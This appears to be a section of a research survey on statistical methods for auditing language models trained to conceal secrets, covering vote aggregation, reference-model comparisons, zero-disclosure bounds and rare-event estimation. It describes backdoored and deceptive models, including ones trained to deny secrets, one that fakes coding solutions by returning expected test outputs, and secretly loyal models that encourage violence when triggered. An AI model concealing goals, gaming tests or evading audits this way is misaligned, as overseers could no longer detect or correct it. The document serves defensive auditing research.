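*AuditBench* concludes that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. Brown and colleagues found nearly the opposite in mathematics, where the right answer was almost always among the attempts but the selection methods couldn't pick it out. Single-word secrets seem closer to the mathematics problems, since the second model in the May 2025 study came up with the right word for 19 of 20 models. Hidden behaviours are harder to put into words. One model wrote programs that just returned the expected test results, and its SAE features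 pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and code but usually didn't guess that the model was faking its solutions, so it usually had no correct hypothesis to test.

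## Combining many responses into one guess

Testing candidates one at a time requires asking the model more questions, but an auditor can also choose a guess from the responses already collected. The simplest method is a plurality vote, in which the auditor sets aside refusals and guesses the most frequent remaining answer.

Voting over language-model responses became popular with self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. They had a model write several chains of reasoning for the same question, then ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. This works when correct chains reach the same answer and mistaken ones reach many different answers. It may fail on a model trained to deny its secret, because that training can steer most of the responses to the same wrong word.

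### How many responses a vote needs

The share of responses that give an answer approaches that answer's probability as the number of responses grows. A plurality vote therefore converges on the secret only if the secret is the model's most probable answer. If the secret is "gold" but the model says "secret" 25% of the time and "gold" 1% of the time, a vote over ten thousand responses will almost certainly produce the wrong guess.

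When the secret does lead, the number of responses depends on the size of the lead. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a response names the secret and $p_2$ the chance that it names the strongest rival. Each response adds one to the secret's lead with probability $p_1$, takes one away with probability $p_2$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average change is $p_1-p_2$ and its variance is $p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2$. The expected lead is $z$ standard deviations above zero when the number of responses is about

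$$n \approx \frac{z^2\left(p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2\right)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Setting $z$ to 1.645 gives the secret a 95% chance of being ahead of its rival. If the secret appears in 3% of responses and its rival in 2%, this takes about 1,350 responses. If the rates are 10% and 5%, it takes about 160. If the secret appears in 3% of responses and each of ten rivals appears in 2%, keeping the total risk of a wrong winner to 5% takes about 3,300.

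These numbers hold only if the responses are independent. If the auditor draws ten responses to each prompt and the outcomes at one prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 1,350 responses have an effective sample size of only about 245. Drawing all of them from one prompt avoids this problem, but the vote then picks the most common answer to that prompt, which may not be the most common answer to other prompts.

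### When more votes make the guess worse

Voting looks most attractive for a secret with two possible values. Suppose an auditor reads one response from a User Gender model and names the right gender 55% of the time. If each guess independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time with 101 guesses and about 98% with 401.

But an auditor can average 55% accuracy across two models while doing much better on one than on the other. Suppose the auditor guesses "male" 70% of the time from the responses of the model with a male user, and 60% of the time from those of the model with a female user. The auditor is then right 70% of the time on the first model and 40% on the second.

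| Guesses in the vote | Right on the male-user model | Right on the female-user model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 57% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% | 57% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Researchers who tested this with 11 responses would find that voting helps and might recommend using more responses, which would make the results worse. Cywiński and colleagues average their User Gender scores over the male and female models, so we can't tell from their published figures whether voting would help on both.

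*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) also found in practice that accuracy under voting can rise and then fall as the number of calls grows, because extra calls help on easy questions and hurt on difficult ones.

Liu (2026) analyzes majority voting on yes-or-no questions in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. A majority vote over many calls is almost certainly right if a single call answers the question correctly more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if it does so less than half the time. Leaving aside questions with a success rate of exactly one half, accuracy with unlimited votes is therefore the share of questions with a success rate above one half. The average success rate across questions doesn't determine this share.

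Researchers who know the answers can sometimes tell from just two responses per question whether voting will help. Liu proves that three votes must beat one, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions, if pairs with exactly one right response are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the gender example these shares are 45% and 22.5%, right at the boundary. Two responses are much less informative about large votes. By Liu's bounds, the same two shares are compatible with an eventual accuracy anywhere from 10% to 100%, because 90% of the questions could have a success rate just under or just over one half, and two responses to each would look practically the same in either case.

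Liu also tested three small models on judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. On the duplicates task, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.2 to 2.0 made single responses less accurate but increased the accuracy gained by voting over five responses from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points. The responses varied more, so their mistakes could cancel out. On the other task, Qwen2.5 7B at temperature 0.2 gave two conflicting responses to only about 0.6% of the questions, so voting could correct almost nothing.

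Voting also reversed the ranking of two setups. Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points behind Llama at 0.2 with one response, but 1.04 points ahead with five votes. Scoring one response at a time can therefore make high temperatures look worse than they are, although these were ordinary classification tasks in which the models had no secret to hide.

### Comparing the counts with a reference model

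In the gender example, the auditor guesses "male" more often than "female" whichever secret the model holds, but how often depends on the secret. Suppose the auditor puts the same questions to a reference model, which lacks the secret, and guesses "male" from 65% of its responses. A rate above 65% for the model being audited then suggests "male", and a rate below it suggests "female". If the auditor knows the reference rate exactly, about 260 responses are enough to identify either secret 95% of the time. If they have to estimate that rate, they need about 500 responses from each model.

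This comparison also corrects for the auditor's own biases. If the lean towards "male" comes from the small model that reads the responses, it would show up in the reference rate too.

However, the reference rate may not fall between the other two. Training on questions about personal health might make both secret-keeping models sound more male than the original model. If the reference rate were 55%, the auditor would guess "male" for both. It is safer to compare the unknown model with two reference models, one trained with each possible secret, and see which it resembles more. Researchers who plant secrets have such models, but most auditors would have to train them.

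For a secret with many possible values, the auditor can compare the frequency of each candidate. Let $p_c$ be the chance that a response from the secret-keeping model names candidate $c$, and $r_c$ the same chance for the reference model. Suppose training multiplied each candidate's chance by some factor $e^{b_c}$, after which all the chances were scaled to sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{r_c\,e^{b_c}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_j r_j\,e^{b_j}$$

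Dividing by $r_c$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p_c}{r_c} = b_c-\log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by this log ratio ranks them by how much training boosted them. A word's general popularity is part of $r_c$ and drops out. The previous section's ranking by token probabilities rests on the same idea, but this version needs only the text of the responses. With $n_c$ mentions in the secret-keeping model's responses and $m_c$ in an equal number from the reference model, the auditor can estimate the score as

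$$s(c)=\log\frac{n_c+\tfrac12}{m_c+\tfrac12}$$

Adding $\tfrac12$ to each count keeps the score finite when a word never appears. The score's standard error is roughly the square root of $1/(n_c+\tfrac12)+1/(m_c+\tfrac12)$. The counts in the table are invented and assume 1,000 responses per model.

| Candidate | Secret-keeping model | Reference model | Score | Score divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
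| "secret" | 250 | 240 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| "silver" | 30 | 28 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| "gold" | 20 | 4 | 1.52 | 2.9 |
| "zeppelin" | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.7 |

A plurality vote would pick "secret", and "gold" would come third. The log ratio puts "gold" first, but it puts "zeppelin" second because of a single mention, so the auditor should also look at the last column. Even a value of 2.9 isn't conclusive when there are many candidates, because about one in 500 could reach it by chance. It makes sense to recount the top few in a fresh batch of responses.

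The algebra works for any two models, but it identifies the secret only if training boosted the secret more than anything else. Training a model to play a guessing game may also make it mention common objects more often, whatever its word is. All its responses share this side effect, so drawing more of them makes the wrong candidates look more certain. A Taboo model trained on a different word would be a better reference than the original model, because it has the same side effects. The method can also fail if training suppressed the secret word, which may then have one of the lowest scores, as in the ranking by token probabilities.

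The original model's behaviour can also contain evidence of the secret. Cywiński and colleagues used original models as a control, giving the auditor the same white-box information from a model without the special training. This information didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except in the Secret Side Constraint family, where the original Llama could already decode some Base64. Subtracting that model's behaviour would remove part of the evidence. Because the secret in this family arrives in the prompt, the auditor could instead ask the secret-keeping model the same question with and without the encoded string and compare the results.

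### Adding up weak clues

Counting answers throws away most of what a hint reveals. A hint about jewellery doesn't name a word, but it is more likely if the word is "gold" than if it is "moon". Bayes' rule says how to combine such clues. For two candidates $c$ and $c'$ and independent responses $h_1,\dots,h_n$,

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid h_1,\dots,h_n)}{P(c'\mid h_1,\dots,h_n)}=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(h_i\mid c)}{P(h_i\mid c')}$$

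The first term on the right is the auditor's opinion before seeing any responses. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the response is more probable under $c$.

In the gender example, an auditor who knows the rates of 70% and 60% adds $\log(0.7/0.6)$, or 0.154, for every "male" guess and subtracts $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.288, for every "female" one. If 70 of 100 guesses are "male", the total is 2.16, so the odds are about 9 to 1 that the user is male. If 60 are "male", the total is −2.26, so the odds are nearly 10 to 1 that the user is female, even though most of the guesses were "male". The total changes sign when about 65% of the guesses are "male", so checking its sign is equivalent to comparing the share of "male" guesses with a reference rate.

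For Taboo hints, the auditor needs to know how probable each hint would be under each candidate word. They could tell the original model that its secret word is "gold", have it calculate the probability of the hint the Taboo model gave, and repeat this for every candidate. They would need token probabilities from the original model but only text from the Taboo model. If each hint is 1.5 times as probable under "gold" as under "silver", ten hints give odds of 58 to 1 in favor of "gold".

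Those odds are probably too confident. The hints are separate draws, but the auditor's probabilities come from a stand-in model and may be wrong in the same way every time. If the Taboo model tends to talk about jewellery more than the original does, every jewellery hint repeats the same error. A rough correction multiplies the total by the effective sample size and divides it by the actual number of hints. With a correlation of 0.5, ten hints are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the odds fall from 58 to 1 to about 2 to 1. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same problem in judging whether an AI system is safe. It argues that combining several pieces of evidence would be straightforward if they were independent, but in practice their uncertainties are correlated.

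### Grouping answers by meaning

A vote can also fail because the right answer is worded in several ways. Suppose 40 responses from a Secret Side Constraint model lead to 12 guesses about capital letters, worded in five ways that appear 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 times. Another six guesses are all "reply briefly". A vote that counts exact wordings picks brevity by 6 to 4, even though capital letters lead by 12 to 6 when guesses with the same meaning are counted together.

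Ignoring capitals and plurals and translating foreign words is usually enough to match single-word answers. For longer answers, the auditor can ask a language model whether two answers are equivalent, or compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When Casademunt and colleagues built their list of facts about censored subjects, they treated two facts as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.7 (identical texts score 1).

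Such a threshold needs checking by hand because embeddings tend to place texts about the same subject close together, so "write only in capitals" and "never write in capitals" may end up in one group. Merging "gold" with "silver" would make the group larger and the guess less specific. Grouping also doesn't separate independent agreement from habit. If one stock phrase accounts for most of a group, its size mainly reflects how often the model uses that phrase.

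Casademunt and colleagues also drew 20 responses to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and kept only facts that appeared at least three times. A fact that appears in 30% of responses passes this filter about 96% of the time, while one that appears in 10% passes about 32% of the time. The filter is sensible for building a reliable answer key, but an auditor who applied it to a secret-keeping model would discard most of the rare disclosures that repeated sampling is meant to find.

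### Pooled answers from censored models

The study of censored Chinese models is the best available test of pooling on concealed knowledge, because Casademunt and colleagues scored the same ten responses separately and together. The single-response score is the average share of the known facts stated in one response. The pooled score is the share of those facts that more responses state correctly than contradict.

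This rule is stricter than pass@10. Suppose each response has a 10% chance of stating a fact and a 20% chance of contradicting it. In a set of ten responses, the fact appears at least once 65% of the time, but more responses state it than contradict it only 18% of the time. If no response contradicts it, one mention is enough.

The table gives the percentage of facts stated on the 90 test questions.

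| Method | Qwen3-32B, one response | Qwen3-32B, ten pooled | Qwen3-VL-8B, one response | Qwen3-VL-8B, ten pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 44.9 | 68.8 | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| Prefilled assistant reply | 52.3 | 77.4 | 21.5 | 36.7 |
| Prefilled user turn | 46.6 | 53.6 | 8.6 | 18.4 |
| Plain-text continuation | 53.5 | 85.1 | 29.2 | 60.9 |
| Truthful examples first | 72.3 | 85.9 | 33.7 | 49.7 |
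| Training on honesty | 55.4 | 77.3 | 52.3 | 73.2 |

In the plain-text method for the larger model, the researchers wrote a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" dodges the question, then let the model continue with the answer of an "Unbiased AI". In the next method, they put 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question. The last method trained the model further on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored subjects, so it requires access to the weights.

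Pooling responses changes which method looks best. On the smaller model, truthful examples beat plain-text continuation by 4.5 points with one response but lose by 11.2 with ten. On the larger model, their lead shrinks from 18.8 points with one response to less than one point with ten. Also on the larger model, the prefilled user turn is slightly ahead of the ordinary question with one response but 15 points behind with ten. Presumably, some methods produce responses that repeat the same facts more often, so they gain less from additional responses.

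Changing the method can still reveal more facts than repeating it. On DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, ten pooled responses to the ordinary question contained 26.1% of the facts, while a single plain-text continuation contained 61.8% on average. Ten plain-text continuations contained 86.7%.

Some of the gain from pooling responses is unrelated to censorship. The uncensored GPT-4.1 mini rose from 82.0% with one response to 97.8% with ten, because each question has about 17 facts and one response doesn't mention them all.

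The pooled contradictions matter just as much to an auditor who has no answer key. With ordinary questions, the smaller model contradicted 43.8% of the facts more often than it stated them, and did the reverse for 26.5%. An auditor who believed the more frequent version would have been wrong on about 62% of the facts where one version was more frequent. For the larger model, the figure is about 24%. Censorship training makes a model repeat the same falsehoods, and each repetition counts as a vote for the falsehood. With plain-text continuation, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted only 2.0% of the facts more often than it stated them, so the counting rule works well once the questioning method prevents most of the lying.

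The choice of questions also affects these percentages. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions, drew five responses to each from Qwen3-32B and had GPT-4.1 score their accuracy, with 0 for falsehoods, 50 for refusals and 100 for correct answers. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and used ten of them to tune their methods. A question that the model always refused would score 50, so this procedure favoured questions that drew false statements. The researchers say they preferred questions that the model sometimes lied about and sometimes answered truthfully, and that questions it always refused would have given much lower baselines. The pooled 68.8% therefore can't be taken as the share of censored knowledge that ten ordinary responses would reveal in general, and the result could be very different for a secret that the model almost always refuses to discuss.

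### Giving every response to one reader

A vote reduces each response to a guess before combining them. A model that reads all the responses together can also use clues that are too weak to identify the secret on their own. Suppose the secret is on a list of 1,000 nouns, each hint fits one noun in ten, and the hints concern unrelated properties. One hint leaves about 100 candidates, but three together leave only the secret and about one other noun.

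An auditor who saw one hint at a time and picked at random among the nouns that fit would name the secret 1% of the time and any particular other noun 0.1% of the time. By the sample-size formula, a vote over those guesses would need about 365 responses to put the secret ahead of even one particular other noun. Reading the hints together has this advantage only if they differ. If all three reveal only that the thing is valuable, the same 100 nouns fit each one.

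The reader may do worse with long inputs, as Cywiński and colleagues warn about their small auditors, and it may be swayed by an answer that many responses repeat. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, a 2026 study in which one model reads the records of many parallel attempts at a task, tries to prevent the second problem by instructing the reader to "count evidence, not trajectories", where a trajectory is the record of one attempt. Under these instructions, a single clear result from a tool should outweigh many attempts that reached another answer by reasoning alone. Where attempts disagree, the reader should check what each one observed.

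For a secret-keeping model, the closest equivalent to a tool result is behaviour that would be hard to explain without the secret, such as an unrequested reply in telegram style. The model's statements about itself are weaker evidence, because it was trained to make false ones. The reader should probably also see how often the reference model produces each answer. Otherwise it can't distinguish a single real disclosure from a stray word produced at high temperature.

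### Merging parallel investigations

The same approach also works for combining whole investigations instead of single responses. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that investigates a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its activations. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

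*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) adopts this procedure and describes it in more detail. Ten agents work separately and write reports. A "super-auditor" then reads the reports and gives a verdict. Before deciding, it can look up the full transcripts and investigate further with the same tools, so it can test the ten agents' hypotheses against each other, which isn't possible with a vote.

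If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. In that case, merging their reports, which succeeded 42% of the time, missed many cases in which one of the reports was right. The agents may instead have tended to fail together, which is plausible because they were copies of the same agent and started from the same point. We can't tell from Anthropic's two success rates which of these happened. A plurality vote would probably have done badly in either case, unless the wrong answers were spread over many different goals.

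The gain also took a lot of extra work. Boyer (2025), in notes for a reading group on Anthropic's work, puts one run at three to eight hours, so ten reports would take 30 to 80 agent-hours before the merging began. The researchers developed and tested their agents on the same hidden-goal model, which they warn may make the results unrepresentative. Searching the training data and reading activations were also key to finding the goal, so the 42% doesn't measure what merging would achieve with text responses alone.

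Egler and colleagues gave their agents a different task, which was to decide whether somebody had fine-tuned a model for harmful purposes. The agents could read the fine-tuning data, and each audit produced a risk score from 0 to 10. With a threshold strict enough to clear every harmless model, separate audits with the full set of tools caught 6.2% of the harmful ones. Allowing one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models raised this to 56.2%. When audits are judged separately, a single high score for a harmless model can therefore force a threshold that misses most harmful models. A super-auditor that sees nine reports with low scores and one with a high score can check the transcript to find out what caused the high score.

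## What can be concluded when no response reveals the secret

Pooling can't help an auditor if none of the responses contains any trace of the secret. But a run of responses without a disclosure still limits how high the disclosure probability can be. If that probability is $p$, all $n$ independent responses fail to disclose the secret with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

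$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the probability $p$ that a response reveals the secret were above $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, a run of $n$ responses without a disclosure would happen less than 5% of the time. Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, this bound is close to $3/n$ for large $n$, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Responses, none with a disclosure | Upper bound on $p$ | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
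| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

### What the bound covers

The bound applies only to the prompts and settings that produced the responses. If the auditor draws equally many responses to each of several prompts, the bound limits the average disclosure probability over those prompts. The probability for one of them could still be well above the average, and a prompt outside the set could have almost any disclosure probability.

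Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much wording and settings affect the chance of a harmful response to requests that models normally refuse. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each request, which generally kept its meaning and weren't designed to get around a refusal. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated the chance of a harmful response at about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the most effective rewording. An auditor who saw 10,000 refusals of the original wording could not have inferred from them how the model would respond to that rewording.

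They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 requests. With greedy decoding, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, at least one response was judged harmful for 74% of the requests. Some of these may be mistakes by the judging model, because a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 on average would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if all the responses were harmless.

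A judge that misses disclosures makes the upper limit on the disclosure probability too low. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit after 30 responses without a flag is 11.9%, not 9.5%.

The bound also doesn't give the probability that the model has a secret, which depends on how often a secret would appear in responses. If an auditor initially puts this probability at 50% and expects a secret to appear in 1% of responses, the probability falls to 43% after 30 responses without a disclosure and to 5% after 300. If a secret would appear in only 0.01% of responses, the probability is still 49% after 300.

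### Thirty responses from a secretly loyal model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user shows extreme views and wants to take action that would benefit this politician, the models encourage it, even if the action is violent. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants. Their training data also contained conversations in which the assistant refused because the user wasn't extreme or supported somebody else.

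The researchers then tested the models with five black-box techniques:

- asking directly about the loyalty
- prefilling the assistant's reply
- prefilling a "hidden scratchpad" in which the model supposedly plans its reply
- having the model continue plain text with no chat format
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation

They wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled three responses to each prompt at temperature 0.8. They repeated this for auditors with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Others knew that models can have secret loyalties, and some of those also knew either the condition that activates this model's loyalty or the politician's name.

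No technique revealed any model's loyalty until the auditor knew the politician's name. With the name, the highest success rate was 17% (5 of 30 responses), when the auditor questioned the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Many combinations of model and technique still revealed nothing.

If none of 30 responses, three to each of ten prompts, reveals the secret, the 95% upper bound on the probability of disclosure is 9.5%. The bound is higher for other prompts of the same kind. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 15 and the bound is about 18%. If each prompt either always reveals the secret or never does, the effective sample size is ten and the bound is 26%.

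Combining all five techniques gives 150 responses for each model and level of knowledge. If none reveals the secret, the average disclosure rate across techniques is at most about 2%, though one technique could still have a rate of 9% if the other four never work. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples are small. If a technique's rate were 1%, its 30 responses would contain no disclosure 74% of the time.

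The scoring was also strict, since a response counted only if it named the politician, described the right condition and involved encouraging extreme action. One that named the right politician but gave a different condition counted as a failure. An auditor could instead count how often each name appears in several hundred responses and compare the counts with those from a model not trained on the secret, which might reveal evidence that this scoring misses.

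### Conditions that the prompts never met

Drawing more samples would probably also have found nothing. In new test conversations that met the condition for the loyalty, it appeared about 70% of the time in all three models. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the user lacked extreme views, and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician. An auditor who asks "Who are you secretly loyal to?" doesn't meet the condition, so repeating the question mostly samples the model's ordinary behaviour. The training conversations taught the model to act on its loyalty but not to describe it, so it may be unable to answer the question.

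Knowing the condition didn't help either, probably because it includes support for this particular politician. A prompt can't fully meet the condition without naming the politician. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing plausible combinations of politician and condition, but warn that trying all of them would be very expensive.

A narrower search might be feasible. When asked directly about the politician it was loyal to, the largest model revealed its loyalty in 10% of responses. At that rate, 29 responses give a 95% chance of at least one disclosure, so an auditor could test a list of 50 politicians with 29 responses each, or 1,450 in total. Using the same number on questions that name nobody would be a waste if those questions have almost no chance of revealing the loyalty.

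Such a search needs controls because a wrong name can also produce apparent disclosures. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model prompts that included the condition and one of five names. They counted a disclosure in 18% of responses to prompts with the right name and in 4% to 8% for each of the four wrong names. With 50 responses per name, the margins of error overlap.

The untrained Qwen models produced no verified disclosures under any of the five techniques, even when the prompts included both the name and the condition. But they were less reliable controls in longer conversations, because a model that is easily persuaded to give harmful advice can look loyal to whoever the user supports. When the automated tool Petri played an extreme supporter of the politician, the smallest untrained model gave responses that looked loyal in 70% of 20 runs, compared with 40% for its trained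 version.

### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

Sampling can also miss facts that nobody trained the model to hide. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight chat models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew one greedy response and 1,000 responses at temperature 1. One of the models was Gemma 2 9B, the starting model for Taboo and User Gender.

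They also trained a linear classifier to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, using a model's activations after it had processed the question and the answer. This measures whether a model can recognise a correct answer even if it doesn't produce it.

Greedy decoding gave the right answer to 21% of the questions, while repeated sampling produced at least one right answer for 44%. For the other 56%, the researchers added the right answer to the list of candidates by hand. The classifier then ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

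Luck may explain some of these cases. The 9% is about a sixth of the questions that got no right response, and a classifier that ranked answers at random would do equally well if each question had five different wrong answers. Luck can't easily explain the overall pattern, because the classifier ranked answers better than every method based on output probabilities, for all three models and all four kinds of question.

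One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. It never produced the recorded answer, "Volvo Buses", though the classifier ranked that answer first. This example is less extreme than those in the 7.2%, because "Volvo" also counted as correct and appeared among the responses.

If none of 1,000 responses contains the right answer, the chance of getting it in any one response could still be up to 0.3%, so some of the missing answers might appear in a few thousand more. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording for each question, and another wording might have drawn out more answers. Still, their models had not been trained to withhold these facts. A secret-keeping model uses its secret more often than Gemma uses a fact such as who made a particular bus, but it has also been trained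 to deny the secret, which makes the secret harder to draw out.

### Estimating disclosures too rare to observe

When a disclosure is too rare to appear in the sample, the observed rate is zero whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a trillion. Researchers have tried other ways to estimate such probabilities, but most of these methods require information that an auditor doesn't have.

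One approach extrapolates from prompts that sometimes work to larger sets of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* converts each prompt's probability $p$ of producing a behaviour into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The paper fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

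Suppose the best of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the best of 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes it will shrink by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It therefore predicts $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, for the best of 10,000 prompts and about 2% for the best of 100,000.

The researchers tested this on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful text, which Angell and colleagues criticise as a hand-made substitute for the probability of any harmful response. In a smaller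 test that drew 100 to 500 responses to each request, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

An auditor who has seen no disclosures can't apply the method to response counts, because the score is undefined when the estimated probability is zero. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as earlier ones. If none of the first 1,000 prompts names the right politician, an auditor can infer little from their scores about prompts that do.

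Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own probability estimates and found them reliable. But they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, so most original requests probably had rewordings in both halves. This makes the test easier than forecasting for new requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its worst performance become accurate, but an auditor can't expect a secret-keeping model to have been trained this way.

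Importance sampling is a more direct way to measure a rare event. Researchers sample from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, then give each response less weight to correct for the alteration. With $k$ responses $y_i$ from the altered model $q$, the estimate for the original model $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 of 500 responses from the altered model disclose the secret, and each of them is 400 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated disclosure probability is $(20/500)/400$, or 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would usually find no disclosure in 500 responses.

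Angell and colleagues made the altered models by adding a refusal-weakening direction to the activations. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires the model's weights and a judge that recognises the behaviour, so it suits researchers who planted a secret and want to know how often it comes out, but not an auditor who is still looking for one.

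They suggest that a later version might need only prefilling and token probabilities. The calculation would be simple for a single opening. If a model writes "My secret word is" once in a million responses, and 4% of the continuations name the word, the model discloses it through this opening once in 25 million responses. Prefilling the opening could then reveal the word in a few dozen attempts, though ordinary sampling would almost never produce it this way.

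### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without needing a single example of it. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most probable output. The true probabilities, which they measured with more than 4 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

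One method splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ real vectors into $n^2$ synthetic ones, some of which may produce the token even if no real one did. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling over inputs.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both methods. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero, which would give false reassurance in an audit. The recombination method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, because two parts of a vector can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. In an audit, that error would raise a false alarm.

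The experiments also differ greatly from an audit. Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding and a single known target token, and drew every input token independently. An auditor would have to repeat the calculation for each candidate secret and compare the results with those from a reference model.

Black-box methods can estimate how often some rare behaviours occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of resources. Resource use is a quantity, so a search can be guided by how close each response comes to the threshold. A Taboo model's hints may also vary in how close they come to naming the word, but two identical refusals don't show which attempt came closer to revealing the secret.

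### When the activations are empty too

White-box tools can also fail to find the secret, because a model can refuse without using it. A model whose secret word is "gold" needs that word to write a good hint, but it can apologize without it. Cywiński and colleagues think this happened especially in the Taboo family, and they attribute the white-box tools' worse performance than prefilling on direct prompts to it.

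Some refusals leave a trace of the secret in the model's activations. When a User Gender model trained on a female user denied knowing the user's gender, the white-box tools found strong signals for "female". This example was chosen for clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The zero-hit bound also applies to these readings. If 5% of refusals contain a trace of the secret, a tool that reads one refusal will find no trace 95% of the time, and an auditor needs to read 59 refusals for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An empty reading also adds little to the evidence from the refusal itself, because both may occur for the same reason, that the model didn't need the secret to refuse.

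Reading the activations makes more sense while the model is doing something that requires the secret, such as giving a hint. For a conditional loyalty, this would probably mean meeting the condition first. Lamerton and Roger expect white-box tools to work better than their black-box techniques, but they didn't test any.

An auditor could also use the classifier from Gekhman and colleagues, which uses the model's activations to score a candidate answer the auditor supplies, so the model doesn't have to bring up the secret itself. The auditor would need a list of candidates and a set of questions with known answers to train the classifier on, and denial training might distort the classifier's scores.

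## Giving black-box methods a budget equal to white-box tools

Reading a model's activations and drawing another response from it are different kinds of work, and there is no fixed exchange rate between them. Someone who wants to compare white-box tools fairly with black-box methods could hold any of these quantities equal:

- responses, the number of texts that the secret-keeping model writes
- tokens, which include the prompt as well as the reply
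- computation, which also depends on the size of the model that processes each token
- reader calls, the number of times the auditor model runs before the final guess is ready
- guesses, since a larger allowance raises any method's score
- tuning effort, the number of settings that researchers try on models whose secrets they know
- one-off costs, such as training an SAE

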